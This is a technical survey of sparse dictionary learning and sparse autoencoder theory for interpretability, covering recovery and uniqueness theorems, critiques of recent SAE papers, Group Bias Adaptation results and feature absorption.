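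These limits all describe the worst case, and typical codes are far easier to recover. Bruckstein and colleagues tested this with a dictionary of 200 random vectors in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, so the theory guaranteed recovery only for codes with one active entry, yet both L1 minimisation and orthogonal matching pursuit recovered random codes with up to 26 active entries.

### Restricted isometry and compressed sensing

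Coherence looks at vectors two at a time and assumes that all their overlaps add up in the worst way. Restricted isometry looks at larger sets directly. A dictionary has this property at level s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

for every code c with at most s nonzero entries. If this holds at level 2k with δ below 1, the spark exceeds 2k, because D(c − c′) can then be zero only if c = c′. It also means that two k-sparse codes that are far apart can't have nearly the same reconstruction, which matters when the data are noisy.

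When δ is small enough, L1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code. This is the basis of compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from fewer measurements than unknowns. A random Gaussian dictionary has a small enough δ, with high probability, when d is at least Ck log(m/k) for some constant C. The number of active latents can then grow in proportion to d, apart from the logarithmic factor, rather than √d.

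For typical codes, Bruckstein and colleagues also give the constant. When m is much larger than d, L1 minimisation with a random dictionary goes from almost always succeeding to almost always failing near

k = d / (2 ln(m/d)).

For d = 768 and m = 12,288 this is about 138, roughly ten times the best limit that coherence can give.

That figure assumes a random dictionary, and a trained one may have many closely related directions. It also assumes solving a separate optimisation problem for each input, whereas an SAE encoder makes a single pass. How large d must be depends heavily on the decoding method. Shi and colleagues report that if one fixed linear map has to read all the features to a given accuracy on every k-sparse input, d must grow nearly as fast as k², even if the directions are chosen to suit the map. A better proof therefore could not raise the √d limit much for such a decoder.

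An encoder with a nonlinearity can do better, at least when the directions can adapt to it. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, jointly trained a linear map to compress known sparse features and a TopK encoder to recover them. The recovered features predicted the compressed activations almost perfectly in the range where compressed sensing guarantees recovery, and less well below it. Joint training let the directions adapt to the encoder, but they are already fixed when an SAE is trained on a finished network.

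### When the dictionary is unknown

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes. Suppose the true dictionary A has n vectors, and another dictionary D, also with n vectors, reproduces all the data exactly using k-sparse codes. The uniqueness theorems give conditions under which D must equal A up to the order and scale of its vectors.

An early theorem of this kind comes from Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*. Its conditions, as listed by Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, apply to both dictionaries and their codes:

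- Each dictionary has a spark above 2k.
- Every code has exactly k active entries.
- Every possible set of k active entries, called a support, occurs in at least k + 1 codes.
- Any k + 1 codes with the same support span k dimensions, and any k + 1 codes whose supports are not all the same span k + 1 dimensions.

Hillar and Sommer dropped nearly all the conditions on D, the dictionary that a learning algorithm would have to produce. In one theorem, they assume that A has a spark above 2k and that the data contain k + 1 random codes for each support, with active values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, every dictionary of n vectors that reproduces the data exactly with k-sparse codes matches A. Because the active values are non-negative, the theorem covers the kind of features that SAE research assumes.

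The main idea of the proof is to isolate individual features by intersecting subspaces. Inputs with the same support fill a k-dimensional subspace, spanned by the k active feature directions. With enough such inputs, the other dictionary must have k vectors that span the same subspace. If k is 2, for example, the plane through a₁ and a₂ meets the plane through a₁ and a₃ in a line along a₁, so the other dictionary needs a vector on that line. For larger k, intersecting the k-dimensional subspaces gives (k − 1)-dimensional ones, and repeating this step eventually gives lines.

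This also explains why the three vectors at 120 degrees could rotate freely when two of them were active at once. Every pair spans the same plane, so there are no lines to find. Their spark is 3, and the theorem requires a spark greater than 4.

### Too many combinations

With n features and k active at a time, there are n choose k possible supports. For 16,384 features with 32 active, this is about 10^99, and each support needs 33 inputs. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors, and no dataset will ever come close to the required number. Most of the supports would never occur anyway, since features for Korean recipes, French contracts and HTTP requests, for example, are unlikely to be active together.

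Garfinkle and Hillar proved in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) that far fewer supports can be enough. Their main condition is that each feature must be the only one common to all the supports that contain it. For example, 16,384 features could be arranged in a 128 by 128 grid, with each input activating one whole row or one whole column. There would be only 256 supports, but they would meet this condition because each feature is the only one in both its row and its column.

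Features that depend on one another can violate this condition. Suppose that a "dog" feature with direction a₂ is active only when an "animal" feature with direction a₁ is active too. Every support that contains "dog" then also contains "animal". For any number t,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ − t z₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ + t a₁)

so a dictionary with a₂ + t a₁ in place of a₂ fits the data just as well, with no more active entries. If z₁ is always at least t z₂, the new activations are non-negative too. A high spark doesn't prevent this, nor does it separate two features that always occur together in the same proportion. Such a pair is a counterexample to a recovery theorem for ordered SAEs by Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, which assumes a spark above 2k but nothing about which features occur together.

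Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires more than (k − 1) times n choose k inputs on each support, because otherwise another dictionary might spread those inputs over many different supports. With 16,384 supports of 32 features each, the total is about 10^105 inputs, which is more than before even though there are fewer supports. In their simulations with small examples, a small fraction of the required number was nearly always enough, but they left open how many inputs are necessary.

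The theorem also covers noise. If D reproduces every input to within a small enough ε, then its vectors, once reordered and rescaled, are off by at most a constant times ε.

It even covers dictionaries that are too wide, which is important because people who train SAEs don't know n. Suppose that every feature occurs in r of the supports used for the theorem, and that D has m vectors, with m larger than n. Then D must still contain at least

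n − (r − 1)(m − n)

of the true vectors, up to noise. When k is 2 or more, r has to be at least 2, so each surplus latent may cost one feature or more. Even in the best case, nothing is left of the guarantee once m reaches 2n. That doesn't prove that wider SAEs fail, but the usual policy of choosing a generous width gets no support from this theorem.

### Algorithms with guarantees

A uniqueness theorem describes what a perfect solver would find, without giving an algorithm for finding it. Researchers who wanted efficient algorithms made stronger assumptions about the data, usually that features are active at random and nearly independently. These assumptions also reduce the number of inputs needed to a realistic level.

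Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, solved the complete case, in which A is square and invertible, so n equals d. They assumed that each feature is active independently with the same probability and that its active values are symmetric around zero. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix, then because A is invertible, each feature's values across all inputs are a weighted sum of the matrix's rows. This sum is unusually sparse, since mixing two features that are rarely active together gives nearly twice as many nonzero entries. Searching for the sparsest combinations of rows therefore recovers the features.

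By this argument, on the order of n log n inputs are enough to determine the dictionary. For 16,384 features, that is about 160,000 inputs times an unknown constant. Spielman and colleagues' algorithm needs more, on the order of n² log² n, because it replaces the count of nonzero entries with the L1 norm, which turns each search into a linear programme. It finds all the features with high probability if the average number active per input is at most on the order of √n, or slightly less, depending on the version. They also proved that algorithms of this kind fail once that number reaches the order of √(n log n).

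The method doesn't resemble SAE training, and it doesn't extend to superposition. To read off one feature exactly, a weighted sum of the rows must cancel every other feature, which requires a direction perpendicular to the other n − 1 feature directions. In superposition, the number of features n exceeds the dimension d, so there is usually no such direction.

Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge and Ankur Moitra (2013) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for overcomplete dictionaries whose coherence is of order 1/√d. They assumed that no small group of features occurs together much more often than it would by chance, and that active values average zero but are individually not too close to zero. The number of active features per input can be slightly below √d, which is about 28 for d = 768. Unlike an SAE, their algorithm compares inputs with one another. Two inputs that share a feature tend to have a larger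 dot product, so the inputs form overlapping clusters, one for each feature. The algorithm estimates each feature's direction from its cluster.

Alekh Agarwal, Animashree Anandkumar and colleagues (2013) analysed a method closer to SAE training. It alternates between finding the codes by L1 minimisation with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary by least squares with the codes fixed. For random sparse codes and a dictionary with restricted isometry, they proved that this converges to the true dictionary if the initial error is at most of order 1/k², where k is the number of active features. With 32 active features, 1/k² is about 0.001. They used a separate procedure to find a starting point this close to the true dictionary. SAE training usually starts from random vectors and learns an encoder instead of solving for each code.

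Boaz Barak, Jonathan Kelner and David Steurer (2014) got past the √d limit for dictionaries with n at most a constant multiple of d. They allowed a small constant fraction of all features to be active, provided the features are only weakly correlated and the signs of their values average out. The running time is n^O(log n), which is more than polynomial, but it becomes polynomial if k is at most n^(1 − c) for some fixed c above zero. Their algorithm computes high-order averages of the data and decomposes them by semidefinite programming (a kind of convex optimisation over matrices), which is very different from gradient descent on an SAE. For d = 768, even a programme of degree four involves a matrix with about 300,000 rows.

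Rémi Gribonval, Rodolphe Jenatton and Francis Bach (2014) studied a loss function that is essentially that of an L1 SAE, except that the best possible code for each input replaces the encoder's output. They assumed random supports, bounded noise and a sparsity limit that depends on the coherence, and proved that the loss has a local minimum near the true dictionary with high probability, even when the dictionary is overcomplete. This is encouraging for L1 training, but the loss may have other minima, including lower ones. Spielman and colleagues had already noted that earlier results of this kind don't guarantee that any efficient algorithm will recover the dictionary.

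Several of these proofs rely on positive and negative values cancelling on average. The features in SAE research are non-negative, and subtracting the mean activation doesn't fix this. A rare feature would then have a small negative value on most inputs and a large positive one on a few, so it would be neither sparse nor symmetric. The features are probably not independent either, since topics, languages and document types make certain features occur together.

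### Which assumptions can be checked

Nobody can compute the spark or coherence of a real network's true dictionary without knowing that dictionary. But Garfinkle and Hillar point out that their theorem can be used to test a proposed solution, by treating the learned dictionary and its codes as if they had generated the data. If the learned dictionary and codes meet the theorem's conditions, every other dictionary of the same width that fits the data with k-sparse codes must agree with them, up to the noise. So if the network's features form such a dictionary, the SAE has found them.

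Some of the conditions are easy to test. Computing the coherence of a learned dictionary takes one dot product per pair of latents, but the result will often be useless, because a single pair with cosine similarity 0.5 reduces the guarantee to one active latent. Certifying the full spark condition is NP-hard, but the theorem only requires that, for each pair of supports it uses, the vectors in the two supports together are linearly independent, which is quick to check for any one pair.

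The condition on supports can also be tested by checking, for each latent, whether some other latent is active on every input that activates it. This would reveal a learned "dog" latent that never fires without "animal", but not two features that the SAE has merged into one latent, since they share a single entry in the code.

Other conditions of the theorem clearly fail or can't be tested. It requires an infeasible number of inputs. It also requires the reconstruction error to be small on every input, but an SAE trained on a real network makes some large errors. Finally, it assumes that the network's features are k-sparse for the k used in training. *Sparse but Wrong* found that most public SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B have too few active latents. If the same is true of most public SAEs for other layers and models, this assumption is doubtful.

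## Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders and their conditions

The guarantees for dictionary-learning algorithms don't apply to an SAE's single-pass encoder and gradient training, so SAEs need their own theorems. Two ICLR 2026 papers provide some. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* looks for the weights that minimise the loss and checks whether they recover the true features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the weights change during training.

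### One active feature at a time

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* studies an SAE without offsets whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder:

c = σ(Wx), x̂ = Wᵀc

Each row of W is then both the encoder row and the decoder vector of one latent. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty. The true features are independent, and each is zero with probability S. Full recovery means the code c equals z on every input, except that the latents may be in a different order and some may be unused.

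The obvious candidate is W = Aᵀ, which uses the true directions, scaled to length 1, as weights. If only feature i is active, latent i receives zᵢ and every other latent j receives zᵢ(aⱼ · aᵢ). With a ReLU, the other latents output zero if none of these dot products is positive, so both the code and the reconstruction are exact. As S approaches 1, the share of the loss from inputs with two or more active features approaches zero, as in Tang and colleagues' approximation, so W = Aᵀ becomes optimal.

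As with that approximation, the limit is very far from ordinary data. For 99% of inputs to have at most one active feature, the average number of active features must be about 0.15, so most inputs have none.

The condition on dot products is also restrictive, because at most 2d nonzero vectors in d dimensions can satisfy it. If we pick one vector v and subtract from every other vector its component along v, the dot products among those other vectors cannot increase, because none of the subtracted components points towards v. At most one of the vectors can shrink to zero, since two vectors exactly opposite to v would have a positive dot product with each other. The remaining vectors lie in d − 1 dimensions and still meet the condition, so repeating the step removes at most two vectors per dimension. For d = 768, the ReLU theorem therefore covers at most 1,536 features. The paper's synthetic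 test puts 200 features into 20 dimensions, where at most 40 could meet the condition.

A TopK activation function with K = 1 (Top-1) doesn't need this condition. A vector of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with itself and less than 1 with any other vector of length 1, so the correct latent always has the largest activation. This argument requires the vectors to have equal lengths. If a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (2, 1), an input containing only a₁ gives the first latent an activation of 1 and the second an activation of 2, so Top-1 selects the wrong latent. The paper's appendix extends the result to larger K, but a Top-2 SAE could keep a second latent whose vector has a positive dot product with the active feature.

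### The uniqueness theorem fails for a ReLU

The paper also states that when m = n, W = Aᵀ is the only optimum, up to order. This uniqueness theorem, mentioned earlier with the three rays, holds for Top-1. If a single latent with weight vector w reproduces aᵢ, then (w · aᵢ)w = aᵢ, so w must point along aᵢ and have length 1.

With a plain ReLU, the three vectors at 120 degrees are a counterexample. Take −√2a₁, −√2a₂ and −√2a₃ as the weight vectors. On the input a₁, the three latents receive −√2, 1/√2 and 1/√2, so the second and third become active. The output is

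−√2 · (1/√2)(a₂ + a₃) = −(a₂ + a₃) = a₁.

By symmetry, the same happens for a₂ and a₃. The loss on single-feature inputs is zero, although every weight vector points in the exact opposite direction to a true feature. The published proof covers only the case of two perpendicular features, and the general result is stated without further proof. The paper's loss has no L1 penalty, which would favour the true directions because the activations sum to √2 here but would sum to 1 with those directions.

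### Several active features

For inputs with more active features, the paper gives two examples in which W = Aᵀ produces the wrong code. The first has a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0, −1), with true values z = (0.5, 1, 0.8). Then x = (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE's code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature, which is the strongest in z, is weaker than the first in the code, and the third is missing.

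An earlier preprint of the paper used z = (1, 1, 0) as its first counterexample, but a ReLU recovers this code. The three latents receive 1, 1 and −1, which the ReLU maps to (1, 1, 0). The code (0, 1, 1) would have worked as a counterexample. In that case a₂ and a₃ cancel, so x is the origin and the SAE loses both features. No other encoder could do better on that input, because x depends on the second and third features only through their difference.

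The second published example uses three vectors at 120 degrees and z = (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The latents receive 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so the code is (0.3, 0, 0), which loses the second and third features. A better encoder could at least keep the second feature, because subtracting 0.3 from each true value gives (0.4, 0.2, 0), which represents the same point x. The SAE's reconstruction also misses x by about 0.17.

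That error is a problem for another of the paper's theorems, which says that W = Aᵀ, padded with unused latents if necessary, minimises the loss at any sparsity when the directions form opposite pairs or polygons. Four latents with weight vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reproduce every point in the plane exactly, which the three true directions plus an unused latent can't do. The proof shows only that the errors average to zero, which doesn't make a solution optimal.

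The same trick works in any dimension d with 2d latents, so reconstruction error alone does not favor the true directions in a ReLU SAE at least that wide.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

The preprint of *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* described its conditions, including extreme sparsity, as necessary and sufficient for recovery. The published abstract says more cautiously that SAEs "generally fail" to fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. The conference presentation likewise says that SAEs fail without extremely sparse features, and the paper's conclusion still calls full disentanglement mathematically impossible under realistic sparsity.

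If full recovery means the right code on every input, this is true for a reason that has little to do with SAEs. When n exceeds d, as with the three vectors at 120 degrees, no method can recover continuously varying feature values from inputs on which all the features are active. If the features are independent, such inputs occasionally occur whenever S is below 1.

The result does not establish how often the code is wrong or by how much. A wrong code also does not imply a wrong dictionary, since the decoder vectors in both published examples are exactly the true directions. Bruckstein and colleagues' experiments with random codes show how far the number of active features can rise above one before recovery fails. The paper's theorems do not settle what happens in that range.

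### The reweighting remedy

The paper proposes a change to the loss meant to help when features are less sparse. If W = Aᵀ, the reconstruction error is A(z − c), which can be small even when z − c is large. In the first example, z − c is (0, 0.8, 0.8), so the squared error in the code is 1.28, but the reconstruction is perfect.

The remedy weights each coordinate of the reconstruction error before squaring, which gives the loss ‖Γ(x − x̂)‖², where Γ is a diagonal matrix of weights. This loss equals the squared error in the code whenever AᵀΓ²A is the identity matrix, so the paper suggests smaller weights for coordinates that mix many features. How much a coordinate mixes is unknown in practice, so the paper uses the coordinate's variance instead and gives more weight to coordinates with higher variance.

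No choice of weights can fix the first example, because its reconstruction error is zero under any weighting. More generally, AᵀΓ²A has rank at most d, so it can't equal the n-by-n identity under superposition. The paper's argument for choosing the weights also assumes one weight per feature, while the loss has one per activation coordinate.

In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, reweighting lowered the error in the code when the features were relatively dense. On Pythia-160M, with TopK SAEs 32 times as wide as the input, it raised an automated interpretability score in all 12 layers, by an average of 3.8 percentage points from baselines between 72% and 80%. This suggests that the latents became more monosemantic, but they did not necessarily come closer to the network's own features.

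### Identifiability up to splitting

Chen, Sheen and colleagues allow several active features per input. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, they first ask whether the data determine the features at all. They treat another dictionary as equivalent if its vectors can be divided into n groups, one per true feature, and some non-negative combination of the vectors in each group points almost exactly along that feature. This definition permits feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one broad one. If both dictionaries have n vectors, they must match one to one.

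They prove that, under four conditions, the data determine the features in this sense, with an error that goes to zero as n grows. They first scale each code to length 1.

- At most k features are active per input, where k stays fixed as n grows.
- A feature's average value, over the inputs where it is active, does not approach zero.
- The cosine similarity between any two feature directions approaches zero as n grows.
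- For any two features i and j, the share of i's inputs that also contain j is well below 1/√n.

The last condition, on co-occurrence, is the least familiar. Suppose we knew which inputs contain feature i and averaged them to estimate its direction, aᵢ. Assume that each of these inputs also contains exactly one other feature, that both features have the value 1, and that all features are perpendicular. If the other feature is drawn equally often from a set of 100, each of the 100 contributes 0.01 to the average. Together they add a vector of length 0.1, so the average has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with aᵢ. If the other feature is always aⱼ, the average is aᵢ + aⱼ, and its cosine similarity with aᵢ is 0.71.

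The conditions rule out some of the splits that the definition allows, because the alternative dictionary must meet them too. For example, the definition would accept a split in which two identical vectors divide one feature's inputs between them. But these vectors have a cosine similarity of 1, so the third condition excludes the dictionary from the comparison.

### Bias adaptation

L1 and TopK SAEs only indirectly control how often each latent is active. Chen and colleagues use a procedure they call bias adaptation, which sets a target frequency for each latent and adjusts the latent's offset to meet it. About every 50 gradient steps, the algorithm counts how often each latent was active on recent inputs. It lowers the offset of any latent that exceeded its target, so that only stronger matches can activate it, and raises the offset of any latent that was almost never active, to prevent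 it from dying. The reconstruction loss trains all the other parameters.

A single target activation frequency would not suit both common and rare features, so Group Bias Adaptation (GBA) divides the latents into groups, typically ten or more, and gives each group its own target. The targets form a geometric sequence, for instance from 10% down to 0.01%.

The theorem about training concerns a simpler algorithm in which all latents form a single group and share one fixed offset, chosen so that each is active on a fraction p of the inputs. A smooth function replaces the ReLU. The theorem assumes that the true directions are random Gaussian vectors and that all features are equally common up to logarithmic factors. The SAE's output is scaled down almost to zero, so the latents don't influence one another during training.

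### Why training finds every feature

In this simplified setting, a large gradient step replaces a latent's weight vector with a weighted average of the inputs that activated it. If a latent starts out somewhat closer to feature i than to any other feature, inputs containing feature i are more likely to activate it and are over-represented in the average. The average therefore points more towards aᵢ than the old weight vector did, which makes the latent more selective in the next step.

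Chen and colleagues turn this into a recursion. Let αₜ be the cosine similarity between the latent and its feature after t steps, and let f be the fraction of inputs that contain the feature. Leaving out noise and logarithmic factors,

1/αₜ ≤ 1 + (p / (f d)) · (1/αₜ₋₁)

For example, with 384 features in 100 dimensions, three active per input, and p = 0.01, f is about 0.008 and the factor p/(f d) is about 0.013. A latent that starts with a typical random similarity of 0.1 reaches at least 0.89 after one step and 0.986 after two.

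The recursion works only if p is well below f d. When p is larger, too many of the activating inputs lack the feature for the latent to align with it. The full theorem also requires p to be at least about 1/n, which is of the same order as f, and below a second limit that approaches √f as k grows. Chen and colleagues call the match between the two frequencies "neuron resonance". If p is in the allowed range and there are enough latents, with high probability every true feature has at least one latent whose cosine similarity with it approaches 1. The number of steps needed doesn't grow with n.

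This result is much stronger than a description of the loss minimum, because it shows that training actually reaches true feature directions. But it covers only the directions of the successful latents, and it gives no way to tell these latents from the rest. It also does not cover the accuracy of the codes, and because its output scale is near zero, the SAE in the theorem hardly reconstructs its input.

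### A million latents per feature

The theorem needs a very wide SAE because each feature depends on a lucky starting point. With k equally strong active features in a code of length 1, each has a value of 1/√k. For a feature of that strength to push a latent over its activation threshold by itself, the latent's initial overlap with the feature has to be √k times the threshold. The overlaps of random latents follow a normal distribution, in which exceeding the threshold has a probability of about p and exceeding √k times the threshold has a probability of about p^k. The SAE therefore needs roughly 1/p^k latents for every feature:

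m ≥ n / p^k, approximately.

With three active features and p = 0.01, the theorem requires a million times n latents, or 384 million for the example with 384 features. But simulations by Chen and colleagues with the same n and d succeeded with up to 1,024 latents, or about 3n.

A larger p reduces the width needed, but the theorem's upper limit on p limits this reduction. At the largest p allowed for k = 3, the width is still about n³, and for larger k it grows to about n^((k + 3)/2). Unequal feature strengths also reduce the width needed, because a feature only needs to be strong on a small share of its inputs. If its value reaches 0.9 on such a share, the width needed for that feature at p = 0.01 falls to about 300n.

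The preprint explains why the simulations need so few latents. With a normal output scale, the gradient depends on the part of x that the SAE has not yet reconstructed. Once one latent has learned a feature, that feature largely disappears from the remaining error, and other latents no longer move towards it. The theorem leaves out this effect, so it doesn't explain why the narrow SAEs succeed. For the published version, Chen and colleagues changed "provable" feature recovery in the subtitle to "theory-grounded", which is fairer because the algorithm differs so much from the one in the proof.

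### Simulations at the edge of the conditions

The co-occurrence condition seems to matter in practice. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues trained a single-group SAE with 2,048 latents on 256 features in 48 dimensions, with three features active per input. They varied the largest co-occurrence between two features and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.946 with it. As the theory predicts, the recovery rate fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, which is 1/16 for n = 256 features. However, one set of simulations can't establish that the threshold scales as 1/√n for other n.

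In other simulations, with 65,536 features, a low-dimensional activation space and about four latents per feature, recovery succeeded only in a narrow band of p close to the feature frequency. With 128 features, the band was wide. In the theory, the narrow band appears when d is below √n, which for a layer with d = 1,536 means n must exceed about 2.4 million. Chen and colleagues expect language models to be in this regime because n is much larger than d, but n can be much larger than d without exceeding d².

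Grouping helped when some features were rarer than others. Chen and colleagues split 384 features into a common half and a rare half. With a single group, recovery dropped markedly once the rare features were less than 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones. GBA still recovered a good portion of the rare features when they were less than 0.1 times as frequent.

Chen and colleagues also compared GBA with TopK on 128 features in 42 dimensions, where half of the inputs had three active features and the other half had 20. With 8,192 latents and a required cosine similarity of 0.9, GBA recovered all the features. TopK recovered 98% with K = 20, but only 24% with K = 30 and 23% with K = 50. These results show that too large a K can sharply reduce recovery. They are weaker evidence that GBA is the better method, because the average input had 11.5 active features and no K below 20 was tried. GBA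 also depends on its settings, and it recovered only 4% of the features when its target frequencies were badly chosen.

### Group Bias Adaptation on language models

Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using roughly 100 million tokens of code or Wikipedia text. At equal sparsity, GBA reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and better than L1 or a single group. The exact settings made little difference as long as there were at least ten groups and the highest target was large, preferably 50%.

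Across six random seeds on one of these layers, only 0.37% of GBA latents (about 240 of 66,000) had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 0.32% (about 210) for TopK. The difference was consistent across pairs of runs, but both numbers are tiny. L1 was more stable than GBA in most of the comparisons, and GBA was more stable only among the 30 or so latents with the highest peak activations. If recovery were nearly complete, far more latents should agree between runs, unless almost all of them are surplus.

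GBA was compared with six other kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B using SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, and had the best score on four of nine measures. It explained 90% of the variance, against 87% for the next best, and kept 97% of its latents alive. It also had the lowest rate of feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its direction, with a score of 0.004 against 0.016 for the runner-up. On two tests of whether switching off a few latents removes a chosen concept, GBA scored 0.30 against the best method's 0.33 on one and 0.18 against 0.31 on the other. GBA came last at detecting known concepts from a few latents, though all seven methods scored between 0.956 and 0.959.

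### How well language data fit the assumptions

The theorems in both papers need far fewer active features than the dozens or hundreds of latents that SAEs typically use for each token of text. The GBA SAE for Gemma-2-2B, for example, had 309 active latents on average. With 50 equally strong features active out of 16,384, Chen and colleagues' theorem would require more than 10^111 latents. The theorem treats the number of active features, k, as a constant, so a large k doesn't contradict any assumption, but it makes the guarantee useless in practice.

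The geometric conditions are harder to judge. Learned directions could be nearly perpendicular, as Chen and colleagues require, though those for related concepts may well lie closer together. The ReLU theorem in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* requires every pair of directions to have a non-positive dot product. This is impossible if a layer with d dimensions encodes more than 2d features, so the theorem doesn't apply under heavy superposition.

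Of the theorem's assumptions, those about frequency and co-occurrence fit language worst. The theorem assumes that all features are about equally common, but some words and topics are thousands of times more common than others, which is why GBA uses groups. With 16,384 features, co-occurrence must also stay well below 1/128, or 0.8%. A feature that is active on 5% of all tokens breaks this limit even if it is independent of all other features, because it appears in about 5% of each one's inputs. Co-occurrence reaches 100% if a "dog" feature is never active without an "animal" feature.

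## What the optimal dictionary looks like when features are nested or dense

The recovery theorems don't cover features like "dog", which never occur without "animal", and such features are common in language. The first signs of how SAEs handle them came from comparing SAEs of different widths trained on the same network. When Bricken and colleagues increased the number of latents from 512 to 4,096 and then to 16,384, the number specific to base64 (a way of writing data as plain text) went from one to three to many more. They called this feature splitting.

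Of the three base64 latents, one was active mainly on letters and one mainly on digits. The third was puzzling until the researchers decoded its strings and found ordinary text. In another of their SAEs, more than a hundred latents responded primarily to the word "the" in different contexts. Some latents merged as others split, so they did not form a simple tree.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, which smaller SAEs only summarise. If so, feature splitting brings an SAE closer to the network's true features. Demian Till argued in 2024 that an SAE with enough latents should instead encode combinations of features, in which case splitting moves it further away. Both views predict more specific latents as the width grows, so we can't tell which is right by observing splitting.

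### Holes in a latent for the letter S

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, described a more troublesome kind of splitting, in which the broad latent survives but fails to fire on some examples of its concept. They studied the first letter of a word because its correct label is always known. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few worked examples ("tartan has the first letter: T") and then a new word, and recorded the activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labels, on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They then looked for the latent whose encoder row was closest to the probe's direction. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, an earlier public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

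No SAE's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did. One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.81. It was active on most of these words, but on "short" a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The "short" latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

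Switching off the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the right letter far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers first removed the S direction from the latent's decoder vector, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. They called this feature absorption because the "short" latent had taken over representing the S.

To measure how common absorption is, "A is for Absorption" counted the words whose first letter a probe classified correctly but all the main latents for that letter missed. A miss counted as absorption if one latent had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. The paper found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets of L1 and TopK SAEs for other models. The rate rose with width and with sparsity. It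 is probably an underestimate because it leaves out words on which the main latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorbed direction.

The measure stops working after layer 17 because the model has by then moved the first-letter information to another token. *SAEBench* (2025) therefore replaced the switching-off step with projections onto the probe's direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses projections and extends the test from letters to families of concepts in GPT-2. But the first-letter task is still the usual test, including in *Tree SAE* (2026), so most measurements of absorption concern spelling.

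### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂ of length 1, and both have the value 1 when active. A labrador input is then a₁ + a₂. With one latent for each feature, representing this input takes two active latents and gives an L1 penalty of 2. A merged latent along a₁ + a₂ lowers the penalty to √2, or about 1.41, with a single activation, just as it does for two features that always occur together.

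The "dog" latent must still fire for other dogs but stay off for labradors. The encoder row a₁ − a₂ achieves this, since its dot product is 1 with a₁ and 0 with a₁ + a₂. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so the sparser one, whose "dog" latent is off for labradors, has the lower loss.

Chanin and colleagues proved that the loss also falls at every step on the way there. Let the "labrador" latent have the decoder vector a₂ + δa₁ and the "dog" latent the encoder row a₁ − δa₂, where δ goes from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The L1 penalty for a labrador input is then 2 − δ. This proof lets the decoder vector grow longer at no cost, which many SAEs do not allow. If its length stays at 1, the penalty is

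1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

An SAE with four latents, trained on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, recovered all four when the features were independent. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE showed absorption in that pair and still recovered the other two. The SAE had exactly as many latents as there were features, and no feature directions overlapped, so neither a shortage of latents nor superposition can explain the failure.

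Nesting doesn't have to be perfect for this to happen. In another experiment, the narrower feature occurred without the broader one 5% of the time. When both were active, the broad latent's activation fell to 0.67, compared with 1 when the broad feature was active alone. Tilting the "labrador" vector slightly towards "dog" reduces the L1 penalty in proportion to the tilt, while the squared error on the exceptions grows only with the square of the tilt, so some tilt always lowers the total loss.

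If every dog belongs to one of several breeds and the SAE has a latent for each breed, the "dog" latent may disappear altogether, which is ordinary feature splitting. Each breed latent then points along "dog" plus its own breed, and the sparsity penalty is 1.41 per input. The faithful dictionary would need one more latent, and its penalty would be 2.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when a single parent latent is cheaper than separate latents for its children, under a penalty of λ per active latent. Each child adds the parent's direction plus a perpendicular part of its own, of length α. If k children are active, separate latents cost λk and leave no error, while a lone parent latent costs λ and leaves a squared error of α²k. The parent is cheaper only when

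λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1).

Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption too, although here the parent replaces the children. For k = 2 the penalty threshold is 2α², but for k = 1 no penalty is large enough. Dog breeds and words starting with S are close to the k = 1 case, because usually only one is present at a time. Keeping only the parent therefore has no benefit for an SAE with room for all of them.

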